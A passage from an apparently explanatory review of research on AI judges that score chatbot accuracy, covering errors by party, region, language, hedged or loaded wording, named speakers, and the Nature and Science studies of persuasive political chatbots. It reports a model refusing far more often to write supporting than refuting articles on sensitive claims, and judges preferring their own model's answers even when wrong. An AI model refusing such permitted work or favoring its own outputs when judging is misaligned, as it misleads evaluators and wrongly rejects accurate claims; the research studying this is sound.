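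These results are limited evidence of how well a model can check a chatbot's claims. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the six in 98% of cases, so the models mainly had to find and copy the answer. With web search, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so it had some of the same advantage. A judge will rarely find a ready-made verdict on something a chatbot has just written. However, choosing among six labels is harder than accepting or rejecting a claim. With search and summaries, GPT-4o correctly labeled 93–98% of the claims in every category except "Pants on Fire", where it correctly labeled only 64%. It apparently labeled most of the remaining "Pants on Fire" claims "False", which would make no difference if it only had to accept or reject them. The reference labels are also open to dispute. *Fact-check?*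 (2026) cites a study of social media posts in which professional fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time.

The paper breaks down results by verdict for only the best and the worst combination of model and evidence, and it doesn't break them down by party. The data set records who made each claim, so researchers could calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for Republican and Democratic politicians.

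DeVerna and colleagues did measure the political leaning of the sources that the two GPT models with search cited. They scored each website by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter. The citations leaned left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact, the most cited site. Nearly 99% of the sources had a "Generally Credible" rating from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, according to a summary of the study by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, where DeVerna works.

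DeVerna and colleagues don't determine whether the left-leaning citations come from the models, the search engine or what is available on the web. They also don't show that the verdicts were biased. Democrats may share an accurate source more often than Republicans do, and a judge that relies on it can still be right equally often about both parties.

### Whether slanted evidence changes the verdict

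In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Bakke and Heggelund tested how slanting the search for evidence affects verdicts. They used a version of HerO, an open-source fact-checking system that has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim and then searches for documents that resemble it. For each of 500 claims, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to write one article supporting the claim, one refuting it and one presenting both sides, and they kept the rest of the system the same.

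The slant of the articles greatly affected the evidence but hardly changed the verdicts. Of all the documents found by searching with supporting or refuting articles, only about 42% turned up in both searches. HerO labeled 28.4% of the claims as supported with the usual articles, 32.4% with supporting articles and 28.4% with refuting ones. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verdict may depend on a few key pieces of evidence, or that the different documents may have contained much the same information.

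This is mostly a null result, which makes the left-leaning citations in DeVerna's study less worrying. But four points is more than the 3.3-point gap between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main in OpenAI's chart, so a slant like this could still matter if it affected only one condition. The experiment compares average verdicts under different prompts and doesn't measure whether errors differ between political sides.

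For 94 of the 500 claims, the model also refused at least once to write a supporting article, but it refused to write a refutation for only two. One of the refusals concerned the false claim that 5G causes COVID-19, where missing support would do no harm. Another concerned a claim about the Trump administration and the singer Billie Eilish. A judge that refuses to look for support for claims on sensitive subjects may wrongly reject accurate ones, which would make a condition that raises such subjects more often look less truthful.

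### Evidence of a political tendency

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training a model to recognize truth can give it a political preference. The experiment used reward models, which score text so that developers can train chatbots to prefer some answers over others. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, including scientific facts and common misconceptions, after removing the few political examples they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, which GPT-3.5 had written.

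The left-leaning statements got a higher average score than the right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training data. The preference was usually stronger in larger models. It was especially strong on the topic of labor unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the models had simply learned that certain words are more common in false statements. This seemed to explain the result for only one of the four training sets, and the cause is still unknown.

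The statements were mostly opinions. A statement like "the government should raise the minimum wage" is neither accurate nor inaccurate, so a low score for it can't be a false rejection. The experiment therefore doesn't measure errors, but it does show a tendency that could affect a judge's verdicts, especially on claims that mix fact with evaluation. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and scored the statements without any evidence. A current judge that reads several web pages before it decides may show much less of this tendency, or none.

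*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) comes closer to measuring errors by party. The study took the positions of four German parties on 38 issues from an official voting advice tool, then asked three models questions that presupposed a false position. One question asked whether voters had found out that the center-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency. A good answer would point out that the party doesn't want this. Every presupposed position was false, so true accuracy was zero for every party, and any difference between parties in how often a model objected is a difference in specificity.

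GPT-4o objected most often when the question was about the far-right AfD. This is differential error, but it may reflect knowledge rather than ideology, because the AfD's positions are distinctive and get a lot of press. The study also concerns claims about what parties want, and the models answered as chatbots, without instructions to check facts. A judge could be better at recognizing false descriptions of the AfD and still be unfair to claims the AfD makes.

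### Topic, wording and age of the claim

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models without search on 61,514 claims in 30 languages and scored them against the verdicts of fact-checking organizations. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 37.1% of the claims about the economy and the environment, compared with 21.9% of those about health. It was wrong on about half of the claims in Serbian and 46% of those in Arabic, but 12.5% of those in Dutch.

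These differences may come partly from the claims themselves. Fact-checkers in one country may publish mostly false claims, while those in another also confirm true ones, and a model that calls most things false will do better on the first country's claims. Saju and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the fact-checkers' label and other features of the claim. The odds of a correct verdict were still less than half as high for Arabic claims as for English ones, and 50–58% as high for Italian and Polish claims, so the mix of labels probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, the regression combines false rejections and false acceptances, so it doesn't show whether Arabic claims would look more or less accurate than they are.

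All five models did better on claims expressed as opinions than on claims stated as fact, although one would expect evaluative language to make a claim harder to judge. GPT-4o was right on 78.8% of the opinions and 64.8% of the claims stated as fact. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models respond to tone and plausibility, which may help more with opinions. Another possible reason is that fact-checkers choose to check an opinion mainly when it contains something clearly false. GPT-3.5 Turbo's advantage on opinions remained in the regression. If a judge treats confident factual statements and opinions differently, two chatbots with different writing styles could get different scores for the same facts, though this study doesn't test that directly.

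The models also didn't do worse on claims newer than their training data. GPT-4o was right on 80.5% of claims from after its official cutoff and 72.6% of earlier ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 79.8% and 66.1%. These results don't show that new claims are easier, because they exclude claims on which the model gave no verdict (43% of the whole set for GPT-4o), and the model may have skipped those it had no information about. Some new claims also concern old events, OpenAI may have trained the models on data from after the official cutoff, and the share of true claims may have changed over time.

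DeVerna and colleagues likewise found that performance was fairly stable from year to year. But both studies used claims that fact-checkers had already examined. Neither tested performance in the first hours after an event, when a judge with search would find only a few early reports.

### Region

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, provide stronger evidence of differential error. They used 600 statements, 100 from each of six world regions, and half of the 600 were true. The true statements came from news outlets in each region and the false ones from the fact-checks of AFP, a news agency. Three models judged each statement on their own, with access to Wikipedia, and with the news article or fact-check that contained the answer. The researchers counted "unclear" as a wrong answer. The Global North here means North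 America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and the Global South means Africa, Latin America and the Middle East:

| Model | Evidence | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 74.7% | 55.3% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 92.0% | 77.7% | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wikipedia | 63.0% | 34.0% | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | None | 89.0% | 75.3% | 13.7 |
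| Llama 3.3 | Wikipedia | 88.3% | 72.0% | 16.3 |

When given the right article, all three models were at least 97% accurate in every region, and the gap between North and South shrank to two points or less. So the models could interpret claims about Africa just as well as other claims, but without the article they lacked the evidence to judge them. These results measure, on real claims, the problem with obscure topics described in the previous section.

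If the true and false statements are evenly split within each region as well, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one. Without evidence, Llama 3.3 was right on 96% of the North American statements and 67% of the African ones, which gives J values of 0.92 and 0.34. (Llama almost never answered "unclear", so its results are the easiest to interpret.) A true gap of ten points between two chatbots would appear as 9.2 points if they talked about North America and 3.4 points if they talked about Africa.

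The drop in accuracy with Wikipedia came almost entirely from "unclear" answers. GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 396 of the 600 statements, including 213 of the 300 true ones. Of its other 204 answers, 197 were correct. Counting "unclear" as "not accurate" would wrongly reject those 213 true statements. Leaving the unclear answers out would avoid those errors, but it would also remove more claims from the condition that covers less documented places.

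Coelho and colleagues report accuracy by region, but not sensitivity and specificity, so the results don't show how much the judge would underrate a chatbot that writes about Africa. A judge that can search the whole web should find more evidence than one limited to Wikipedia. Current models probably know more about every region than the 2024 models tested, but they may not have improved equally on Africa and North America.

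### Language

Differences between languages are easier to test, because researchers can translate a claim without changing whether it is true. *Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026) evaluated models on 4,500 claims in nine languages and found that they did better on claims from languages with a lot of digital text. Further training on the task and changes to the prompt each reduced the differences. The study covers several skills, including classifying claims as true or false and producing evidence. Better overall performance in one language doesn't show whether the judge makes more false rejections or more false acceptances in the others.

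*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) cites four recent papers in which AI judges gave inconsistent verdicts on the same content in different languages. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects accuracy. They gave eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages. Half of the claims were true. Because the claims were the same in every language, any difference in performance had to come from the models or the translations. The researchers took the translations from an existing data set and did not review them.

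AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect model gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. All eight models scored higher in English than their average across the other languages, and the mean gap was 0.046. The gap was largest for the two smallest models, at 0.116 and 0.130. The smallest, Llama-3B, scored 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing.

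The models' internal activations often contained information about whether a claim was true that their answers did not reflect. A simple classifier that Ahmad and colleagues trained on Llama-3B's activations separated true from false Arabic claims with an AUROC of 0.871. Adjusting the activations for other languages to resemble those for English closed 75% of the gap on average, without retraining the models.

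This is differential error, but the study doesn't show its direction. AUROC, like correlation, doesn't change if a model scores every Arabic claim ten points lower. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated accuracy, they set a separate cutoff for each language so that about half of the claims counted as true. Because half of the claims were true, false rejections and false acceptances were roughly equal in number in every language. Using one cutoff for all languages would not guarantee this balance.

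A judge that is less accurate in one language can make a chatbot seem less truthful in that language when most of its claims are accurate, even without a shift in the scores. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of both true and false claims in English, and on 70% of both in Arabic. If 80% of the chatbot's claims are accurate in each language, the judge accepts 68% of the English claims and 62% of the Arabic ones.

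Larger models had much smaller gaps, 0.006 for Qwen-32B and 0.014 for Llama-70B. Ahmad and colleagues also report an average gap of 0.014 for DeepSeek-67B, but their scores for the individual languages give that average only if Arabic is excluded. The model scored 0.642 in Arabic and 0.875 in English, and including Arabic raises its average gap to about 0.045.

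## Evidence that judge errors vary with wording, attribution and the model that wrote the claim

Even within one language, two chatbots can phrase the same fact very differently. Prompts for persuasive arguments will probably produce more loaded words than prompts for neutral summaries, and some models hedge more than others. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a rubric for political slant that lists several such habits, including using harsh words for opponents and hedging inconvenient facts while stating convenient ones flatly. If one of these habits affects a judge's verdicts, the judge's errors will differ between conditions where the habit is common and conditions where it is rare.

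Suppose a judge accepts hedged claims 10 percentage points less often than equally accurate plain ones. If one chatbot hedges 40% of its claims and another hedges 10%, the first will look 3 points less truthful.

The most informative experiments keep the fact the same and change only the wording.

### Loaded words in German claims

Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025), in *PolBiX*, did this with German euphemisms and dysphemisms, words that make something sound better or worse than it is. They used pairs such as "coal power plants" and *Dreckschleudern* ("dirt slingers"), or "pension cut" and "pension robbery". They took 126 such expressions from published sources and had GPT-4o mini generate 450 more pairs. Then they searched fact-checks, tweets and news articles for sentences containing one word of a pair and swapped in the other. They found 3,677 claims and kept the 930 in which two annotators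 thought the swap had not changed the factual meaning. Five annotators also decided whether each word was judgmental and whether the new word was typical of people further to the left or right.

Six models without web search answered "True" or "False" for each claim three times. A regression then estimated how the new word affected the odds of a "True", controlling for the model's verdict on the original claim and for whether that claim was true. Here are the results as odds ratios, where a number below 1 means that the model accepted such claims less often:

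| Model | Judgmental word, simple prompt | Judgmental word, "objective" prompt | Shift to the right, simple prompt | Shift to the right, "objective" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
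| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | – | 0.76 | – |

Judgmental words made every model more likely to answer "False". For GPT-4o mini, the odds ratio was 0.42, which would reduce an acceptance rate of 90% to 79%. The political direction of the new word mattered less. With all topics combined, it had a significant effect only for the two Llama models with the simple prompt, and both favored left-leaning words. o4-mini tended to favor left-leaning words on social topics and right-leaning words on economic ones, so these effects mostly canceled out in its overall figure.

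Comparing the two effects this way slightly understates the effect of political leaning. The regression has one coefficient for direction, so going from a left-leaning word to a right-leaning one is presumably two steps. For Llama 4 Maverick, two steps give an odds ratio of 0.57, about the same as for a judgmental word.

The "objective" prompt, which added a sentence asking the models to evaluate each claim "independently of opinions or political interpretation", didn't help much. The effect of judgmental words grew for two models and shrank for three, but it remained significant for all five. Llama 3.3 went from favoring left-leaning words overall to favoring right-leaning words on economic topics. Llama 4 Maverick gave no valid answer to 92% of the "objective" prompts, so Jakob and colleagues left those results out.

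The study measures changes in verdicts but doesn't report them separately for true and false claims. Whether the rejected claims are true or false, the extra rejections would make a condition with more loaded language look less truthful.

Some of the rejections may be reasonable. The word list pairs "job seekers" with "work-shy people", for example, and a judge could fairly object that the second phrase makes an additional claim. The annotators also often disagreed about political direction, and most leaned left. A judge that can look up the facts may depend less on tone than these models did, but it could still reject an accurate figure because of the adjective next to it.

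### Hedged and confident wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports sensitivity and specificity directly, although it doesn't use those terms. The researchers took answers to trivia questions that people had already marked as correct or incorrect, and made a hedged version ("I'm not sure, but…") and a confident version ("I am confident that…") of each. Five judges then compared every version with a reference answer. Of the 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had written, 844 were correct:

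| Judge | Sensitivity, neutral | Sensitivity, hedged | Specificity, neutral | Specificity, hedged | Change in share judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% | −17 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% | +2 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% | −5 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% | −4 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% | −46 points |

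The last column follows from the other columns and the share of answers that were correct (84.4%). With GPT-4o as the judge, a chatbot that hedged every answer would appear 17 points less accurate than one that gave the same answers plainly. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's sensitivity by only 6.6 points on answers from a different chatbot, Bing, so the size of the effect also depends on which chatbot wrote the answers. Confident wording had little effect on GPT-4o.

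Hedging barely affected human annotators. Groups of three each judged 100 neutral, confident or hedged answers, and their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. If human labels are the reference standard, the effect of hedging on the AI judges' verdicts is an error.

These judges are old, and newer ones may ignore such phrases. Splitting an answer into claims may also remove "I'm not sure, but" before the claim reaches the judge. A hedge inside the claim, such as "roughly 30%", is more likely to remain.

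*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested hedges of this kind on 11 open-weight models. Each model had to decide whether a table or figure supported a claim from a scientific paper. Every claim appeared once with the original evidence, which supported it, and once with altered evidence, which refuted it. Another model then rewrote the claims in several styles. For example, the cautious version of "46.6% of participants were primary school graduates" began with "approximately 46.6%".

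This time hedging made the judges more lenient. Averaged across the 11 models, the rate of "supported" answers rose by about 4 percentage points when the evidence supported the claim and by about 6 when it refuted the claim. Adding a single cautious word raised these rates by roughly 1 and 2 points, respectively. Rewriting claims to impress reviewers made several models less lenient, while correcting the grammar changed little.

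Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are robust because the models' accuracy and F1 mostly stayed the same. They ran each model ten times per claim and took the majority verdict. Most claims got nearly the same answer every time, so a small shift rarely changed that verdict. But most evaluators run a judge once. If they used the same settings, the share of claims judged accurate would rise by the same 4 to 6 points, even if F1 stayed the same.

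The two experiments probably produced different results because they used different hedges. "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about the whole answer, and a judge may treat it as a failure to answer. "Roughly 30%" weakens the claim, which makes it easier to satisfy. A chatbot's hedging can therefore raise or lower its score, depending on the kind of hedge.

The experiment by Wu and colleagues also comes closest to testing precise figures against vague statements. A vague claim is true in more situations than a precise one, so a judge should sometimes accept "roughly 30%" and reject "30%". But the shifts remained after the researchers removed rewrites that put a hedge in front of a number or comparison, so vagueness about figures doesn't explain all of them. Human annotators thought 82% of the rewrites they checked kept the original meaning.

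### Length, formatting and dialect

AI judges can prefer longer answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) padded answers with repeated list items and found that this could fool every judge it tested, though GPT-4 was fooled much less often than the others.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of length from that of accuracy. The study built answers from a fixed number of true and false statements and wrote each one either tersely or with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Fifteen judges, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.8, chose the better answer in each pair. When the content was equally good, GPT-4o mini always preferred the elaborated answer. It also always preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points. It preferred answers without obvious filler, so its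 bias was toward text that seemed substantive. Cheap judges had a strong bias toward elaboration, while the most capable ones had none.

Each set of answers contained five that were entirely correct. Counting how many comparisons each answer won, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, identified only half of them, and adding more comparisons didn't help. Correcting for how elaborate the answers were raised that share to 82%, but only because Xu and colleagues had made elaboration unrelated to quality.

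The judge's verdicts on real data can't show whether this assumption holds. The usual statistical model gives each answer a quality score and adds a bonus *c* if the answer is elaborated. If every elaborated answer is one point better than assumed and the bonus is one point smaller, the model predicts the same verdicts. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real comparisons. They could separate bias from quality only by having people label some answers or by showing the judge the same content in a short and an elaborated form.

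The same problem arises when a judge that checks single claims rejects long claims more often than short ones. Elaboration probably matters less for this kind of judge than for one that scores whole answers, because splitting an answer into claims removes most of the padding.

There is less evidence on dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote test questions in several English dialects. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell by 5–16 points among questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English, with the largest drops in Singaporean and African American English. This selection exaggerates the drop, because some of the original correct answers were lucky. Average accuracy across all questions fell by less. The models answered questions rather than checking claims, so the study only suggests that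 a judge might make more errors on claims from a chatbot that writes in a dialect.

### The named speaker or source

A judge may also see who made a claim. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 controversial topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, which either gave no source or attributed the statement to a person (with or without a nationality) or an AI model.

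When no source was given, agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models, by as much as 6.2 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and less than 3 for o3-mini. DeepSeek gave one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

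DeepSeek's written reasoning about that statement included the expectation that a Chinese person would support the One-China Principle. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) therefore suggests that models' ratings may depend on whether a position fits its source, rather than simply on the source's nationality. The results on other topics partly support this. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. A judge that works this way would rate claims most harshly when they are unexpected from their source, such as a conservative politician's argument for a carbon tax.

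Attributing a post to a politician can also change how models rate it. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), language models playing Spanish voters rated their support for the same posts, on a scale from −1 to 1, without a name and under the names of three party leaders. Naming the center-left or center-right leader lowered support by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal of the radical right lowered it by 0.19.

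Both experiments measured agreement or support rather than false rejections, and many of the statements were opinions. In the Spanish study, the models were also supposed to react like voters. A judge clearly told to check facts may ignore the speaker. Still, evaluators can easily avoid the problem by hiding the chatbot's name, the prompt and the assigned political side from the judge. Hiding a politician's name is harder if it is part of the claim, because of "the minister said that crime fell" and "crime fell", one can be true when the other is false.

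### When a judge favors its own answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* called a judge's preference for its own answers "self-enhancement bias". Researchers now usually call it self-preference. A judge may accept more claims from its own model simply because those claims are more accurate, just as it may accept more claims from one political side for that reason.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used math problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks with known correct answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without seeing which model had written each one. They could choose either answer or call a tie.

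When the strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On math problems where only one of the two answers was correct, the largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time on math and 73% of the time on factual questions. Weaker models made this mistake less often.

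These results are compatible because strong models are rarely the ones in error. If 100 pairs of answers each contained one correct answer, and the judge's own model wrote 96 of the correct ones, a judge that always preferred its own model's answer would be right 96% of the time but catch none of that model's four errors. In a fact-checking comparison, such a judge would have low specificity on its own model's claims, and its overall accuracy would not show this.

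The 86% doesn't show that the judge recognizes and favors its own writing, because a judge that believes the answer to a problem is 12 will probably accept 12 from any model. Testing for favoritism would require showing the judge the same answer twice, presented once as its own and once as someone else's. Germani and Spitale did this with statements on controversial topics, and three of their four models agreed slightly less with statements they were told they had written.

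Other evidence is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for leading models to judge their own model family more leniently, and its comparisons between models stayed stable when a different judge did the grading. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's response style and the data from later stages of its training both affect its self-preference. However, that study's reference standard was three other AI models, which may make some of the same mistakes as the judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that letting a judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

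### Errors that models share

Using a judge from another company avoids direct self-preference, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

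Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better judges will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may therefore be harder for another AI model to notice.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Here is an invented example with 100 questions, where the judge knows the right answer to 80 of them and both chatbots know 70:

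| | Chatbot A, related to the judge | Chatbot B, unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 70 |
| Questions that both the chatbot and the judge get wrong | 15 | 14 |
| Correct answers the judge rejects | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 10 | 8 |
| Answers judged correct | 75 | 72 |

The judge makes A look three points better than B because it shares more errors with A. It also overrates both chatbots, as Kim and colleagues found for models less accurate than the judge. Models more accurate than the judge were underrated, because the judge rejects any correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. An old judge can therefore understate a new chatbot's improvement, for example by rejecting the chatbot's correction of a common misconception.

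A judge with web search can sometimes find evidence that contradicts what it learned in training, so its answers don't depend on training alone. Shared errors are most likely to matter when the search finds nothing useful and the judge relies on its training.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even closer relationship between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Even excellent forecasters would have somewhat correlated errors, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Settled facts don't involve such surprises, so the correlation is probably lower in fact-checking. But if judges share errors at all, combining several of them removes less error than it would if their errors were independent.

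### How asking for more facts can lower measured accuracy

Several of these features can change at once. When a prompt asks a chatbot for more facts, it will probably write longer answers with more names, dates and figures. Researchers have found that measured accuracy falls under such a prompt in political conversations. An invented example shows how a judge could produce this result even if the chatbot stayed equally accurate:

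1. The default prompt yields 1,000 claims. Of these, 800 are general, such as "the city has built new bike lanes", and 200 are specific, such as "the city built 14 kilometers of bike lanes in 2019".
2. The information prompt yields 2,000 claims from the same number of conversations. The number of general claims stays at 800, but there are now 1,200 specific ones.
3. With both prompts, 90% of the general claims and 90% of the specific claims are accurate.
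4. The judge accepts 95% of the accurate general claims, since many pages mention the bike lanes. It accepts only 80% of the accurate specific claims, because the exact length appears only in a council document that its search often misses.
5. Rejecting claims without a source also catches more errors. The judge's specificity is 80% on general claims and 90% on specific ones.

The judge then produces these results:

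| | Default prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Accurate claims | 900 | 1,800 |
| False rejections | 72 | 252 |
| False acceptances | 18 | 28 |
| Claims judged accurate | 846 | 1,576 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share judged accurate | 84.6% | 78.8% |

Measured accuracy falls by almost six points. The judge is right on 88% of all 3,000 claims, so a pooled validation figure would not show this drop. Better evidence would help, and DeVerna and colleagues argue that work on automated fact-checking should now focus on improving web search.

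The same two percentages could also reflect a real decline in accuracy. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity on every claim would report 84.6% and 78.8% if true accuracy fell from about 86% to 78%. This is plausible too, because a chatbot can get an exact figure wrong more easily than a general statement.

Recording why the judge rejected each claim can help distinguish the two explanations. If most of the additional rejections occurred because the judge found no source, it may be missing evidence for true claims. Rejections based on contradicting sources suggest real errors. But the judge may also find no source because the chatbot invented a figure, so people still need to check a sample of the claims from both prompts.

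## Two large studies of political chatbots and what their judge validation shows

In late 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two large experiments on how well chatbots can change people's political views. Both used an AI judge to score the chatbots' accuracy. In the *Nature* study, chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-leaning candidates. In the *Science* study, they were less accurate when instructed to use many facts. Both teams checked their judge against people, but mainly with correlations and agreement ratings, which can't show whether the judge made the same errors in each of the conditions they compared.

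### Chatbots arguing for candidates in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with an AI in August and September 2024 about that year's presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and to a conversation about either a policy or a personal quality of the candidates. They built the chatbot by combining GPT-4o with Perplexity, an AI search service, and instructed it to base its arguments on facts.

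In 2025 the researchers ran similar experiments in Canada, with chatbots arguing for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with chatbots arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The American conversations moved people about 2–3 points on a 0 to 100 scale toward the chatbot's candidate, and the effects in Canada and Poland were several times larger.

To measure accuracy in the American experiment, Lin and colleagues used Sonar Huge 128k-online, a Perplexity model with web search. It scored each chatbot message from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The pro-Trump messages scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris ones. The right-leaning chatbots also scored lower in Canada and Poland, but the gaps were much smaller and depended on the chatbot's instructions. The Canadian and Polish figures here follow from the regression coefficients in the supplement:

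| Country | Chatbot's instructions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Standard | 22.5 |
| Canada | Standard | 2.2 |
| Canada | Use no facts | 7.2 |
| Poland | Standard | 6.3 |
| Poland | Use no facts | 5.2 |
| Poland | Don't personalize | 11.7 |
| Poland | No advice on how to persuade | 7.0 |

The two Canadian gaps average 4.7 points. With the standard instructions, the Canadian gap was 2.9 points when the chatbot was a GPT model and 1.4 points when it was Llama, but this difference could be due to chance.

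In another regression in the supplement, the American gap shrank from about 35 points in the chatbot's first message to 9 points in its fourth, mainly because the pro-Trump messages improved. Averaged over the conversation, the gap was about 18 points when the subject was a policy and 25 when it was a personal quality, so vague praise of a candidate's character can't be the whole explanation.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the gap was specific to their chatbot. They had 12 other models, including Grok, Llama and DeepSeek, write a first reply to 400 of the American participants. The pro-Trump replies scored 48.7 points lower on average, and lower for every model. But the same judge scored these replies, so if it underrates arguments for Trump, it will do so whichever model writes them.

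Vargiu and Nai (2025), two of the paper's referees, wrote the commentary that *Nature* published with it, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They described the claims for right-leaning candidates as "substantially more inaccurate" across countries and models, and suggested that chatbots may exploit imbalances in what they "know". A press summary from Nature Asia (2025) quoted this explanation. Vargiu and Nai did not discuss whether the judge might have caused part of the gap. "Substantially" fits the American result much better than the Canadian one.

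### The case that the judge was fair

Lin and colleagues tested the judge in two ways. First, they had a Perplexity model rate 207 news articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers had already rated these articles for a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues. The model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average ratings, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.62.

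Part of this advantage arises because the average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating. But the model's average correlation with the individual fact-checkers was still 0.69, so it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. Its scores separated true articles from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97 on the 114 articles that all three fact-checkers put in the same category, and 0.79 on the other 93.

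In the second test, 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans read messages from the American experiment with the judge's evaluations, and rated their agreement with each evaluation on a six-point scale. About 20 people rated each of the 80 messages. Average agreement was 4.37, and the average for each message was above the midpoint of 3.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap "cannot be dismissed as resulting from bias" in the judge.

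There is a good case for this conclusion. A crowd that is half Republican is hard to accuse of leaning left, which is a common complaint from people who distrust professional fact-checkers. The earlier study also found that the average ratings of such crowds agree well with those of professionals. If the judge had invented faults in the pro-Trump messages, the crowd would probably have rejected at least a few of its evaluations.

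Other results in the study are also evidence against a crude bias in the judge. In an experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts, chatbots argued for or against legalizing psychedelics, and their accuracy scores differed by one point, which was not significant. So the judge doesn't produce a large gap whenever two chatbots disagree. If it took 22 points off every message that supported Trump, the gap could have shrunk from 35 points to 9 only if the messages' accuracy also changed.

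### What the two tests could have missed

Both tests could still have missed a large differential error. None of the 207 articles was a chatbot's argument for a candidate. The fact-checkers had rated the articles years earlier, so the model could probably find published fact-checks of some of them online, as GPT-4o often did in the PolitiFact study by DeVerna and colleagues.

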